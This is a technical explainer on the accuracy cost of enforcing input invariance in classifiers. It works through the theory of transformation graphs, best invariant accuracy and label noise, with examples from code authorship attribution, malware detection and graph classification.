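# Accuracy–robustness trade-offs for classifiers that enforce input invariance

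## What it means to enforce invariance, and which accuracy is at stake

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit to an image or an author to a piece of source code. It is invariant to a change if making that change to an input never alters the label it assigns. Engineers enforce invariance when they believe the change doesn't affect the correct label, as with rotating a microscope image of tissue, and also when they expect someone to make the change to fool the classifier. Enforcing invariance can lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending largely on whether the inputs that the change connects have the same correct label.

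Authorship attribution of source code illustrates the difficulty. A classifier can learn programmers' stylistic habits from files by known authors and then name the author of a new file. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, took a snippet by author A from Google Code Jam, a programming competition, changed a for-loop to a while-loop, and replaced the C++ output operator with the older C function printf. The program behaved exactly as before, but the classifier attributed it to author B. An automated search over such edits, run on files from 204 programmers, cut the accuracy of two attribution methods from over 88% to 1%. Newer models are more resistant but still vulnerable. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, adapted seven language models for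 code to the task. Rewrites fooled six of them less often than they fooled an earlier neural method, on which the attack succeeded 42% of the time.

The obvious fix is to require the classifier to give the same answer for both versions of the program, but then it must ignore the stylistic differences between them, which are a partly reliable clue to who wrote the program. If B really does prefer while-loops and printf, then some of the programs with those features are B's own work.

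### Inputs, labels and transformation sets

Write x for an input, y for its label, D for the distribution that produces pairs (x, y), and μ(x) for the probability of drawing x. The label distribution is

η_l(x) = Pr(y = l | x),

the probability of label l given the input. A long and idiosyncratic program may have one author with probability close to 1. A ten-line answer to a standard exercise is another matter, since several people may have written it character for character, and η then splits among them.

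The transformation set T(x) contains every input that the allowed changes can reach from x, including x itself. For exact transformations Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, start from a list of permitted single steps, write x → z when one step leads from x to z, and let the attacker take as many steps as they like:

T(x) = {z : x →…→ z in zero or more steps}.

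In their example, a program p₀ has its for loop rewritten as a while loop, then printf replaced with cout, then 0/1 replaced with false/true. The result is p₃, and T(p₀) contains all four versions. These transformations are reversible, meaning that whenever x can become z, z can become x. An equivalence group is a maximal set of inputs that can all be turned into one another through reversible transformations. Some changes are not reversible. For example, a malware author may be able to add superfluous library calls to a program but not remove the calls it needs to function.

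Quiring and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. T(x) is therefore defined by a list of rewrites, each of which they design to preserve behaviour, rather than as "all programs with the same behaviour".

For small perturbations the set is a neighbourhood,

T(x) = {z : d(x, z) ≤ ε},

where d measures distance and ε is the perturbation budget. An example is every image that differs from x by at most a slight change of brightness in each pixel. Steps do not chain here. If z lies within ε of x and w lies within ε of z, w may still lie outside T(x), so neighbourhoods overlap without coinciding.

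An invariant classifier f satisfies f(z) = f(x) for every x and every z in T(x).

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that f classifies correctly:

natural accuracy = Pr(f(x) = y).

If f names the right author for 90 files out of 100 as they stand, its natural accuracy is 90%.

Even a perfect learner may fall short of 100%, because the input may not settle the label. The Bayes error is the smallest error rate that any classifier can have on unaltered inputs:

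Bayes error = Σ_x μ(x) · (1 − max_l η_l(x)).

An earlier paper by the same group, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues' *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020), gives the example of a piece of ransomware and a harmless zip tool, which may look identical in the features that a malware detector reads. If three quarters of the programs with those features are zip tools, the best available answer is "harmless", which is wrong a quarter of the time. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, use a photograph of what looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. In both examples the input itself is ambiguous, whereas label noise consists of random mistakes in the recorded labels, which a more careful annotator could remove.

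Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that f classifies correctly both as they are and after every allowed change:

robust accuracy = Pr(f(z) = y for every z in T(x)).

Suppose that 60 of the 90 correctly attributed files keep their correct author through every permitted rewrite. Robust accuracy is then 60%. It can never exceed natural accuracy, because T(x) contains x. This definition compares the classifier's answer on an altered input with y, the label of the original input. In *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, Liu (2026) distinguishes this choice from two alternatives, which compare the new answer with the classifier's own earlier answer or with the true label of the altered input. Liu argues that some contradictions in the literature disappear once authors say which comparison they mean.

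Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which a verification method V has proved robust correctness:

certified accuracy = Pr(V proves that f(z) = y for every z in T(x)).

If the verifier finds a proof for 45 of those 60 files, certified accuracy is 45%. A sound verifier never certifies an input that some change can break, but it may fail to certify one that nothing can break. Attacks err in the opposite direction, since an input that survives one search may fall to a better one. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, accordingly describe verification and attack as approaching the same quantity from below and from above:

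certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under a particular attack.

Certified accuracy can be well below robust accuracy. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) reports a network for handwritten digits on which one verifier certified 22% of inputs. Running a verifier that needs less computation first, and the original one only where the first failed, raised the figure to 36% for the same network. The upper bound on robust accuracy was 48%. In principle the original, tighter verifier should have sufficed alone, but its computation did not converge on some inputs. A rise in certified accuracy can therefore come from a better classifier or from a better proof.

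### The constant classifier

Strip correctness out of robust accuracy and what remains is robustness in the narrow sense, the probability that f gives the same answer throughout T(x):

robustness = Pr(f(z) = f(x) for every z in T(x)).

A classifier that returns the same label for every input is useless, yet it scores a perfect 1 on this measure, whatever the transformations are. The Code Jam collection contains eight files from each of its 204 programmers, so a classifier that always answers "author A" has a natural and a robust accuracy of 1/204, or about 0.5%.

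Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020), in *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, turn this observation into a postulate: a constant classifier is always maximally robust. Robustness and accuracy are therefore separate objectives, which may or may not conflict. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) uses the same example to argue that classifiers should be both robust and precise.

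On the real line, a classifier that is invariant at every point to perturbations of size up to ε must be constant, because any two points can be connected by steps no longer than ε and the prediction cannot change at any step. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because it measures stability only around inputs that D produces, and a stable prediction counts only if it is also correct.

### Four ways to seek invariance

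Normalisation and built-in symmetry guarantee invariance, provided that the implementation is exact. A training penalty and adversarial training only encourage it.

**Normalisation** replaces each input x by one fixed representative of its equivalence group, N(x), both before training and before prediction. The prediction is f(N(x)), which guarantees that two inputs with the same representative receive the same label, whatever f is. For program code an exact N can be very hard to compute, so Wang and colleagues use a heuristic that ranks programs by features such as the number of for-loops and applies rewrites that lower the rank until none does. Two equivalent programs could in principle end up in different forms, and the guarantee would then not apply to them. It also does not cover attackers who use rewrites that N does not handle.

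In work on images, the same idea is usually called canonicalisation. Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling*, explain that it works with any predictor, including one that is already trained, as long as the procedure for choosing the standard pose responds consistently when the input moves. Their procedure samples the correcting transformation at random, so its theoretical guarantee applies to the distribution of answers, not to each answer.

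**Symmetry built into the network** restricts the functions that the network can compute. Such networks usually use equivariant layers, whose output changes in a predictable way when the input changes. A layer that is equivariant to quarter-turns applies each filter in all four orientations, so turning the image only turns and reorders the layer's output. Pooling over the orientations then removes the difference, which in theory makes the network invariant for any setting of the weights. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, show that layers that skip pixels can break this property. With image width i, filter width k and step length s, a layer samples the same pixels before and after a quarter-turn only if s divides i − k exactly. They trained a small network with k = 3 and s = 2 to tell an image from its own rotated copy, which an invariant network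 cannot do. The network failed on 33 × 33 inputs, where i − k is 30, but succeeded perfectly on 32 × 32 inputs, where i − k is 29.

**A penalty during training** leaves the network free and charges it for inconsistency. In one version from Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, training minimises the average of

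ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max over z in T(x) of ‖f(x) − f(z)‖²,

where f(x) now stands for the vector of label scores, ℓ is the ordinary training loss and λ sets the price of inconsistency. At any finite price the network may find some inconsistency worth paying for. Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, prove that penalised training reaches the same optimum as built-in invariance in the limit of a very strong penalty, though for linear networks only.

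Data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the examples to the training set, is a closely related method. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) explains that augmentation spreads the training signal over many versions of an input, whereas normalisation, or canonicalisation, maps them all to one. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) note that augmentation does not guarantee symmetry, and they develop tests for how much symmetry a network has learned. They explain that people accept this limitation because, with the same amount of compute, unconstrained networks that learn from transformed inputs can outperform networks with the symmetry built in.

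**Adversarial training** looks for the worst changed version of each example and trains on that. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) casts it as a maximisation inside a minimisation:

minimise over f the average of max over z in T(x) of ℓ(f(z), y).

The weak point is the inner maximisation, because a real search covers only a small part of T(x) and the network can still be wrong on the rest. The problem is especially bad for chains of program rewrites, where Wang and colleagues show that finding the worst version is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A verifier can still certify particular inputs afterwards, but the training itself doesn't provide that proof.

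Yang and colleagues note that adversarial training is formally a special case of training with a penalty. If the penalty is the worst loss on T(x) minus the loss on x, and λ = 1, the loss on x cancels, leaving only the worst loss on T(x). But a constant classifier has a high loss under adversarial training, which compares the network's answers with y, while the squared penalty above is zero for such a classifier because it only compares the answers with one another. Adversarial training therefore aims for robust accuracy, and invariance is at most a by-product.

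### Distributional and algorithmic loss

Suppose now that a team enforces invariance by one of these methods and natural accuracy falls. Wang and colleagues distinguish two possible causes.

A distributional loss arises when one transformation set contains inputs with different most likely labels. An invariant classifier must give all of them the same label, so it will be wrong about some. More data or a larger network cannot help, because the constraint applies to every invariant classifier. Wang and colleagues cite an example in which the number line is divided into intervals of length ε and neighbouring intervals have different labels. Every point then lies within ε of a point with another label, so a classifier that labels the whole line correctly is not robust at any point. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) likewise describes its trade-off as a property of the data distribution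 that would persist even with unlimited data.

An algorithmic loss is a shortfall from what some classifier could have achieved on the same distribution. It can result from too few examples, a model too simple to express a good answer, or an optimiser that stops at a poor solution. The incomplete search inside adversarial training is another cause. Exact normalisation guarantees invariance, but f must still be trained on a finite number of normalised examples and can learn badly.

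The distributional part of the accuracy loss from invariance is the best natural accuracy of an unconstrained classifier (1 minus the Bayes error) minus the best natural accuracy of an invariant one. An invariant classifier reaches its best accuracy by giving each set of connected inputs the label with the largest total probability. The difference is never negative because no invariant classifier can beat the best unconstrained one.

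Enforcing invariance can raise measured accuracy by reducing the algorithmic loss. A learner that doesn't have to discover from examples that a rotated cell is still the same cell can learn more from the examples it has, and Duan and Montúfar give this saving in data as a main reason for building invariant models. But the constraint can also increase the algorithmic loss, and the measured change in accuracy combines either effect with the distributional loss. A drop of five points in an experiment could therefore reflect an unavoidable conflict between labels or merely a weak search during training. Telling these apart requires a calculation on the label distribution itself.

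## The best accuracy when a group of inputs must share one label

The calculation starts from what Wang and colleagues call the relational graph. Every possible input is a node, and an arrow runs from x to z whenever a single permitted step turns x into z. T(x) consists of x and every input reachable from x by following arrows.

If we ignore the direction of the arrows, the graph splits into connected components. Any two inputs in a component are linked by a chain of arrows, each pointing either way, and no arrow runs between components. If the transformations are reversible, the components are the equivalence groups. An input that no transformation affects is its own component.

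### One label per component

Wang and colleagues observe that a classifier f is robust at every input, and therefore invariant, exactly when it gives all inputs in each component the same label.

One half of the proof uses the fact that a path of arrows never leaves its component. T(x) therefore lies inside the component of x, so a classifier with one label per component assigns the same label to every input in T(x).

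For the converse, suppose f is robust everywhere and take any two inputs x and z in the same component. Some chain x = v₀, v₁, …, v_k = z links them, with an arrow between each input and the next. If the arrow runs from v_i to v_{i+1}, then v_{i+1} lies in T(v_i), and robustness at v_i gives f(v_i) = f(v_{i+1}). If the arrow runs the other way, robustness at v_{i+1} gives the same equation. Together, these equations give f(x) = f(z).

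The converse can fail if "everywhere" excludes inputs that never occur in practice. Suppose x can become either z₁ or z₂, and neither can become anything else. An invariant classifier must give z₁ and z₂ the same label even if x never occurs. When transformations are one-way, enforcing invariance can therefore reduce accuracy more than is necessary for high robust accuracy.

### Deriving the formula

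Any classifier is right about x with the probability of the label that it assigns to x, so

natural accuracy = Σ_x μ(x) · η_{f(x)}(x).

An invariant classifier has a single label l_C for each component C, and its accuracy is therefore

Σ_C Σ_{x∈C} μ(x) · η_{l_C}(x).

The choice of label in one component has no effect on any other component. The total is therefore largest when each l_C maximises its own inner sum:

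best invariant accuracy = Σ_C max_l Σ_{x∈C} μ(x) · η_l(x).

No invariant classifier can exceed this accuracy, and the classifier that gives each component its most likely label achieves it. Its robust accuracy is the same, because no allowed change to an input alters its prediction.

The 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues prints the definition of η as Pr(y ≠ l | x), which must be a misprint for Pr(y = l | x). The same sentence describes η in words as the probability that x has label l, and with the inequality sign the formula would select the label most often wrong.

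The most likely label depends on how probable the inputs are, not how many there are. If a component holds one very common program by author A and fifty rare variants by author B, the best single label may be A. The same majority rule appears in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) for finite symmetry groups, and *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) replaces the inner sum with an integral for continuous groups.

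The distributional loss, or cost of invariance, also splits by component. The contribution of C is

Σ_{x∈C} μ(x) · (max_l η_l(x) − η_{l_C}(x)).

Each term is the accuracy the classifier loses at x by using the component's label instead of the best label for x alone. The component's contribution is zero exactly when the same label is the most likely one for every input in C that occurs. Inputs in C can still be ambiguous in that case. Ambiguity and label noise, which enters the formula through η, lower the accuracy of every classifier, invariant or not.

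### A worked example

Suppose only the inputs a, b and c occur, and the labels are 0 and 1. The last two columns give the probability of the input times the probability of each label for that input.

| Input | μ | η₁ | Label 1: μ · η₁ | Label 0: μ · (1 − η₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

An unconstrained classifier chooses the label with the larger probability in each row. It predicts 1, 0 and 1, so its accuracy is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.81. The remaining 0.19 is the Bayes error.

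If a transformation now connects a and b, an invariant classifier must give them the same label. Their combined probability is 0.45 + 0.06 = 0.51 for label 1 and 0.05 + 0.24 = 0.29 for label 0, so the best shared label is 1. Adding 0.12 for c gives a best invariant accuracy of 0.63. This is 0.18 lower than without the invariance requirement, because b now contributes 0.06 instead of 0.24.

Joining a and c instead doesn't lower the best accuracy, because label 1 is the better answer for both, even though their probabilities of label 1 differ (0.9 against 0.6). Their totals are 0.57 for label 1 and 0.13 for label 0, and with 0.24 for b the accuracy is still 0.81.

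### The cost of one more transformation

Wang and colleagues prove that adding a transformation never raises the best invariant accuracy. Write S_l(C) for the inner sum Σ_{x∈C} μ(x) · η_l(x), the total probability of label l in component C. A new arrow from x to z either lands inside an existing component, in which case nothing changes, or joins two components A and B into one. All other components stay as they were, so the change in accuracy is

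max_l [S_l(A) + S_l(B)] − max_l S_l(A) − max_l S_l(B).

The label that attains the first maximum has a total of at most max_l S_l(A) in A and at most max_l S_l(B) in B, so the change cannot be positive. The change is zero only if A and B share a most likely label. If a component has several equally likely best labels, only one of them needs to be a best label for the other component.

With two labels, each component has a margin, the difference between its totals for the two labels. If A and B have larger totals for different labels, joining them lowers the best accuracy by the smaller of their margins. In the example, the margins are 0.40 for a, 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18 for b and 0.04 for c, so joining b and c would lower the best accuracy by only 0.04, to 0.77.

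Whether a new transformation lowers the best accuracy depends on the more probable label in each of the two components it joins, which can differ from the more probable labels of the two inputs it connects. Suppose that b and c are already in one component. Label 0 is more probable in that component, by 0.32 to 0.18, although label 1 is more probable for c alone. Adding a transformation between a and c now lowers the accuracy from 0.77 to 0.63, whereas it would not have lowered it before b and c were joined. Conversely, once a and b share a component, adding a transformation between b and c doesn't lower the accuracy, even though b and c have opposite labels. The total loss of accuracy is 0.18 in either order.

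With more than two labels, the best shared label may not be the best one for either component alone. Suppose components A and B each have probability 0.5. In A, author 1 accounts for 0.28 of this and author 3 for 0.22, while in B, author 2 accounts for 0.28 and author 3 for 0.22. Labelling the components separately gives an accuracy of 0.56, but if they must share a label, the best choice is author 3, with an accuracy of 0.44. This could well matter in authorship attribution, where a classifier chooses among hundreds of names and several people may write similar code.

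A numerical experiment from outside the literature on invariance shows the same pattern. Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Classification at the Accuracy Limit*, drew points in a plane from two overlapping clouds centred half a unit to the left and right of the origin. The best possible accuracy was about 0.69, and three kinds of classifier reached it. Replacing each coordinate by its sign collapsed the plane to four points without changing the accuracy, but replacing each coordinate by its cosine lowered the accuracy to 0.5, no better than guessing.

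Both results follow from the formula. Taking signs merges only points on the same side of the vertical axis, and these have the same most likely label. The cosine of a number equals the cosine of its negative, so taking cosines merges each point on the left with its mirror image on the right, where the other label is as likely as the first label is on the left. Taking signs therefore discards a great deal of information without lowering the best accuracy, while taking cosines looks milder but removes the one distinction the classifier needs.

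### Same behaviour, different label

A rewrite that preserves what a program does can still connect inputs with different labels. This is because η is how often each label occurs with a given input in the data, and programmers' habits can link a label to features that have no effect when the program runs.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a ransomware detector, extending their example of zip tools that look like ransomware. Suppose the makers of zip tools agree on a secret pattern and add it to their code, where it does nothing. Let x be the features without the pattern and z the features with it. In ordinary data, z now indicates a zip tool, while x is mostly ransomware. But anyone can add the pattern without changing a program's behaviour, so an arrow runs from x to z, and an invariant detector must give both the same label.

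In a 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues describe malware that can often perform the same function through either of two programming interfaces, one open-source and the other a secured version that requires authentication. Most malware writers use the open-source interface because it is more convenient, so its presence is strong evidence of malware. A more capable attacker can compromise the authentication, switch to the secured interface and escape detection. They conclude that a detector that relies on this clue gives a false sense of security.

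Every program keeps its label in these examples, so ransomware with the secret pattern is still ransomware. The mix of programs differs between x and z, and it reflects what their authors were doing when someone collected the data. The formula measures the accuracy lost to invariance on that distribution. Once malware authors learn the pattern, η at z shifts and the unconstrained detector loses its advantage, so the formula may overstate the lost accuracy in the long run.

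The argument is weaker for authorship, where much of the evidence is stylistic habits. Wang and colleagues leave the renaming of variables and functions out of their normaliser because normalising names could obscure who wrote the code. Including renaming could not have raised the best invariant accuracy and might have lowered it, but leaving it out means an attacker can still use it.

### A known distribution, an exact list and an unlimited model

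The formula gives an exact limit only if μ and η are known. In practice, people have a finite dataset and count the labels in each group. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, did this for eleven collections of graphs, which are structures made of nodes and the links between them. A common family of graph neural networks cannot distinguish two graphs if the Weisfeiler-Leman test gives them the same summary. The test repeatedly recolours each node according to its neighbours' colours and then counts the colours, so renumbering the nodes does not change the summary. Zopf put graphs with the same summary into one group and gave each group its majority label.

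The ceiling was 88.60% on one collection derived from the film database IMDb and 63.27% on another. The test separated all the structurally different graphs in both collections, so the loss came from graphs that were identical except for the numbering of their nodes but had different labels. This loss would affect any classifier that ignores the numbering. On the MUTAG collection, one round of recolouring gave only 32% of the distinct graphs a summary of their own, yet the ceiling was 95.74% because most graphs that shared a summary also shared a label. A second round split the groups further and raised the ceiling to 99.47%, and a third raised it to 100%. By the theorem about added transformations, merging groups can't raise the ceiling, so splitting them can't lower it.

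Such counts tend to overestimate the best achievable accuracy. Suppose an input has label 1 with probability 0.6 and is the only member of its group in the sample. The group then contains only one label, so the count gives a ceiling of 100%, although the true limit is 60%. A high ceiling on a dataset of mostly one-member groups is therefore weak evidence that the labels do not conflict.

In *SoK: Where Do Flow Labels Come From?*, Huang and Yang (2026) grouped 310,242 recorded connections from encrypted internet traffic by protocol, number of packets, and the sizes and directions of the first 20 payloads. They then calculated the best possible balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each label), which is equivalent to using the formula above with all labels made equally common. For 16 applications, this limit was 0.56. Adding timing and packet headers raised it to 0.61, and then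 adding network addresses and port numbers raised it to 0.96. But a nearest-neighbour classifier improved only from 0.43 to 0.49 at that last step. Huang and Yang point out that even attaching a random number to each connection would raise the limit, because it would split the groups.

A ceiling also applies only to the data it was calculated on. One published classifier had a reported accuracy of 0.987, but Huang and Yang found a ceiling of 0.46 on the full dataset, using the kinds of features its developers had declared. When they reconstructed the developers' selection of packets, the ceiling rose to 0.90. They suspect that the reported accuracy still exceeds this ceiling because of sequence numbers that reveal which connection a packet belongs to.

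The second requirement is an exact list of transformations. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender and the attacker both know it, and compare this to knowing ε for small perturbations. Published lists are less reliable than this assumes. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) took 39 supposedly meaning-preserving transformations from four code repositories, including the one by Quiring and colleagues, whose attack Wang and colleagues defend against. They applied the transformations to C and C++ functions from open-source projects and inspected up to 20 results for each. Twenty-three of the 39 changed what the code did. Some may work better on the short competition programs for which Quiring and colleagues wrote theirs, but a guarantee about behaviour should not depend on that.

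The theorem about added transformations indicates whether such errors raise or lower the result. A missing transformation leaves components too small, so the formula's value is either correct or too high. A faulty transformation adds an arrow that should not be there and can make the value too low. If the list has both defects, the value is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Even with a perfect list, enumerating the components of real programs is seldom feasible. If a program uses n interface functions and each has k equivalent versions, substitution alone produces kⁿ variants.

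The derivation assumes the classifier can assign any label to each component, but real models are more limited. Zopf trained four networks to fit the same graphs. On the first IMDb collection, a simple network that took the Weisfeiler-Leman summaries as input reached the 88.60% ceiling, while the best of three standard graph networks reached 73.70%. On a collection of Reddit graphs with a ceiling of 100%, none of the four networks exceeded 60%.

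For a limited model, normalisation can even raise the best attainable accuracy. Wang and colleagues construct an example with five yes-or-no features, x₁, x₁′, x₂, x₃ and x₄, in which x₁ and x₁′ stand for interchangeable interface functions. The correct label is 1 if the program has

- x₂ and x₃, or
- x₂ and at least one of x₁ and x₁′, or
- x₃, x₄ and at least one of x₁ and x₁′.

A linear classifier adds up a weight for each feature present and answers 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. It would have to answer 1 for {x₁′, x₂} and 0 for {x₂, x₄}, which requires x₁′ to have a larger weight than x₄. It would also have to answer 1 for {x₁, x₃, x₄} and 0 for {x₁, x₁′, x₃}, which requires x₁′ to have a smaller weight than x₄. No linear classifier can satisfy both conditions. If normalisation replaces x₁ and x₁′ with a single feature meaning "at least one of them", then weights of 0.4 for that feature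 and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 for x₂, x₃ and x₄, with a threshold of 1, classify every input correctly. This does not contradict the theorem, because an unlimited classifier would have been perfect without normalisation. Normalisation helps the linear classifier because it performs the "at least one" operation, which is not linear, before the classifier is applied.

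## How label noise and probabilistic labels change the limit

The error of the best invariant classifier is the Bayes error, which comes from uncertain labels, plus the cost of invariance, which comes from giving inputs their group's label instead of their own most likely one:

1 − best invariant accuracy = Σ_x μ(x) · (1 − max_l η_l(x)) + Σ_C Σ_{x∈C} μ(x) · (max_l η_l(x) − η_{l_C}(x)).

In the example with inputs a, b and c, where a transformation connects a and b, the two parts are 0.19 and 0.18, which add up to 0.37.

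Removing transformations from the list can reduce only the second part. The first part falls if the classifier receives more information about each input or if someone corrects annotators' labeling mistakes.

How the error divides into label noise and error added by enforcing invariance depends on what counts as the input. Normalisation gives a and b the same representative, so anyone who sees only the normalised data finds a single input that has label 1 about 64% of the time. The Bayes error of the normalised data is 0.37, and it is impossible to tell from that data alone that almost half of this error comes from merging two inputs with opposite labels. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) defines a quantity equal to the Bayes error after a transformation minus the Bayes error before it. If the transformation is exact normalisation, this quantity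 is the error added by enforcing invariance.

### Noisy test labels

Suppose that each recorded test label is wrong with probability ρ, whatever the input and its label, and that the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1. A classifier with accuracy A on the original labels can score a point on the noisy ones in two ways. It may predict the original label and the noise may leave that label alone, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)A. Or it may predict a different label and the noise may happen to produce that one, with probability (1 − A) · ρ/(K − 1). Adding these gives

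accuracy on noisy labels = (1 − Kρ/(K − 1)) · A + ρ/(K − 1).

*Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic et al., 2020) gives an equivalent formula for the Bayes error. Its ρ is the probability of replacing a label with a random draw from all K labels. The draw can return the original label, so with two classes, a replacement rate of 20% changes only 10% of the labels.

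For K = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the formula becomes 0.8A + 0.1. Applying it to the example gives:

| | Original labels | 10% uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| Best unconstrained accuracy | 0.81 | 0.748 |
| Best invariant accuracy | 0.63 | 0.604 |
| Bayes error | 0.19 | 0.252 |
| Cost of invariance | 0.18 | 0.144 |

Uniform noise pulls every accuracy towards 1/K, the accuracy of random guessing, and shrinks the difference between any two classifiers by the same factor. An experiment on badly labelled data can therefore understate the accuracy lost by enforcing invariance. If the noise rate ρ is known, dividing the measured difference by 1 − Kρ/(K − 1) recovers the difference on clean labels. Here, that gives 0.144 / 0.8 = 0.18.

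People's labelling errors are seldom spread evenly across classes. Renggli and colleagues report the noise rates in CIFAR-N, which contains relabelled versions of two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In one version with ten classes, 9% of the labels were wrong overall, but the rate ranged from 3% to 17% between classes. In the version with 100 classes, 40% were wrong overall, and the rate ranged from 8% to 85%. Renggli and colleagues also show that class-dependent noise raises the Bayes error by the probability that the most likely label changes into another, minus the probability that another label changes into the most likely one. This holds as long as the noise doesn't change which label is most likely for each input.

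Class-dependent noise can raise the measured cost of invariance as well as lower it. In the example, the whole cost comes from b, where label 0 is correct with total probability 0.24 and label 1 with 0.06. If 10% of the test labels that should be 1 become 0, the totals become 0.246 and 0.054, and the cost rises from 0.18 to 0.192. If 10% of the 0s become 1s instead, the cost falls to 0.132.

### Noisy training labels

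Noise in the test labels changes a classifier's score, while noise in the training labels can change the classifier. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, a learner finds the most likely noisy label for each input or group. Training noise then does harm only where this label differs from the most likely original label.

Uniform noise does not change which label has the largest total, for a single input or a group, as long as ρ is below (K − 1)/K. It multiplies every label's total by the same positive factor and then adds the same amount to each, so their order stays the same.

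Class-dependent noise can reverse the majority in a group before it reverses the majority for a single input in that group. The thresholds that follow are a derivation from the formula for the best invariant accuracy, not a published result. Suppose that a fraction r of the 1s in the training set become 0s, while the 0s stay correct. If label 1 originally has share p, it keeps its majority only while p(1 − r) > 1/2, that is, while

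r < 1 − 1/(2p).

| Inputs that share a label | Original share of label 1 | Flip rate that reverses the majority |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| c alone | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| a and b | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| a and c | 0.81 | 0.39 |

Mixing a with b, whose labels are mostly 0, halves the flip rate that a can withstand. At r = 0.25, an unconstrained learner still labels a as 1 and b as 0 but now gets c wrong, so its accuracy on the original labels is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.77. An invariant learner that must treat a and b alike labels everything 0 and scores 0.37. The gap has grown from 0.18 to 0.40.

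The transformation could instead connect a and c, which have the same most likely label. At r = 0.25, the unconstrained learner switches c to label 0, but the invariant learner keeps both at label 1 because the labels of a are clearer. The invariant learner scores 0.81 and the unconstrained one 0.77. Invariance that does not reduce accuracy with clean labels can thus raise it when the training labels are noisy, even with unlimited data.

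In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove a general limit for inputs whose most likely label changes when noise is added. If such inputs have total probability ε, then in the worst case a learner's error exceeds the Bayes error by at least ε(K − 1)/K, however many noisy examples it has. In the first case above, at r = 0.25, only c has the wrong majority for the unconstrained learner, but all three inputs do for the invariant one. Zhu and colleagues also show that ignoring the noise and training as usual is close to optimal in the worst case. Their limit assumes that the learner has no other information about the noise. If r is known, the learner can recover the original majority in each group by dividing the number of 1s by 1 − r.

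Pooling also helps when examples are few. Suppose that five rewrites of a program have the same label distribution, with label 1 at probability 0.6, and that the training set contains five examples of each rewrite. A learner that takes the majority label for each rewrite separately chooses the wrong label 32% of the time. If it pools all 25 examples, the error rate falls to 15%.

The number of examples needed for a given reliability grows roughly as 1/(p − 1/2)². With two labels, uniform noise multiplies p − 1/2 by 1 − 2ρ, so 10% noise raises the number of examples by about 56%, and 40% noise multiplies it by 25. Pooling is therefore most useful when labels are noisy, provided the pooled inputs have the same most likely label. If their most likely labels differ, as they do for a and b, extra examples only increase the learner's confidence in a label that is wrong for one of them.

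### Tipping points in experiments

Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, use "tipping point" for the noise level at which classification breaks down. For uniform noise over K classes, the tipping point is (K − 1)/K, or 90% with ten classes. They also consider class-dependent noise in which errors spread evenly over s wrong labels. At noise level ε, the original label keeps a share 1 − ε of the examples and each wrong label receives ε/s, so the tipping point is s/(s + 1). If all the errors in a class go to one other class, the tipping point is 50%, regardless of the number of classes.

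Their general formula for class-dependent noise assumes that labels also flip back from the other classes at the corresponding rate. If labels flip only one way, the noise can cause harm at a lower flip rate. Label 1 loses its majority at input a when 44% of the 1s flip, and at input c when 17% do.

To test the theory, Oyen and colleagues drew points from up to ten overlapping clouds in a plane and trained a small neural network on 100 noisily labeled examples per class. Under uniform and class-dependent noise, its accuracy on clean labels stayed high until about the predicted tipping point and then fell steeply. When the chance of a labeling error depended on a point's position, the network could lose much of its accuracy at noise levels of only 10% to 20%.

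The abstract attributes this vulnerability to noise at decision boundaries, but in the experiments the most harmful errors were far from the true boundaries, among the points with the most certain labels. When errors are concentrated there, they create a false boundary. This can happen even at a noise level of 10%, because that figure is an average and most labels in one region can still be wrong. Errors near a true boundary do less harm because they affect points that are hard to classify anyway.

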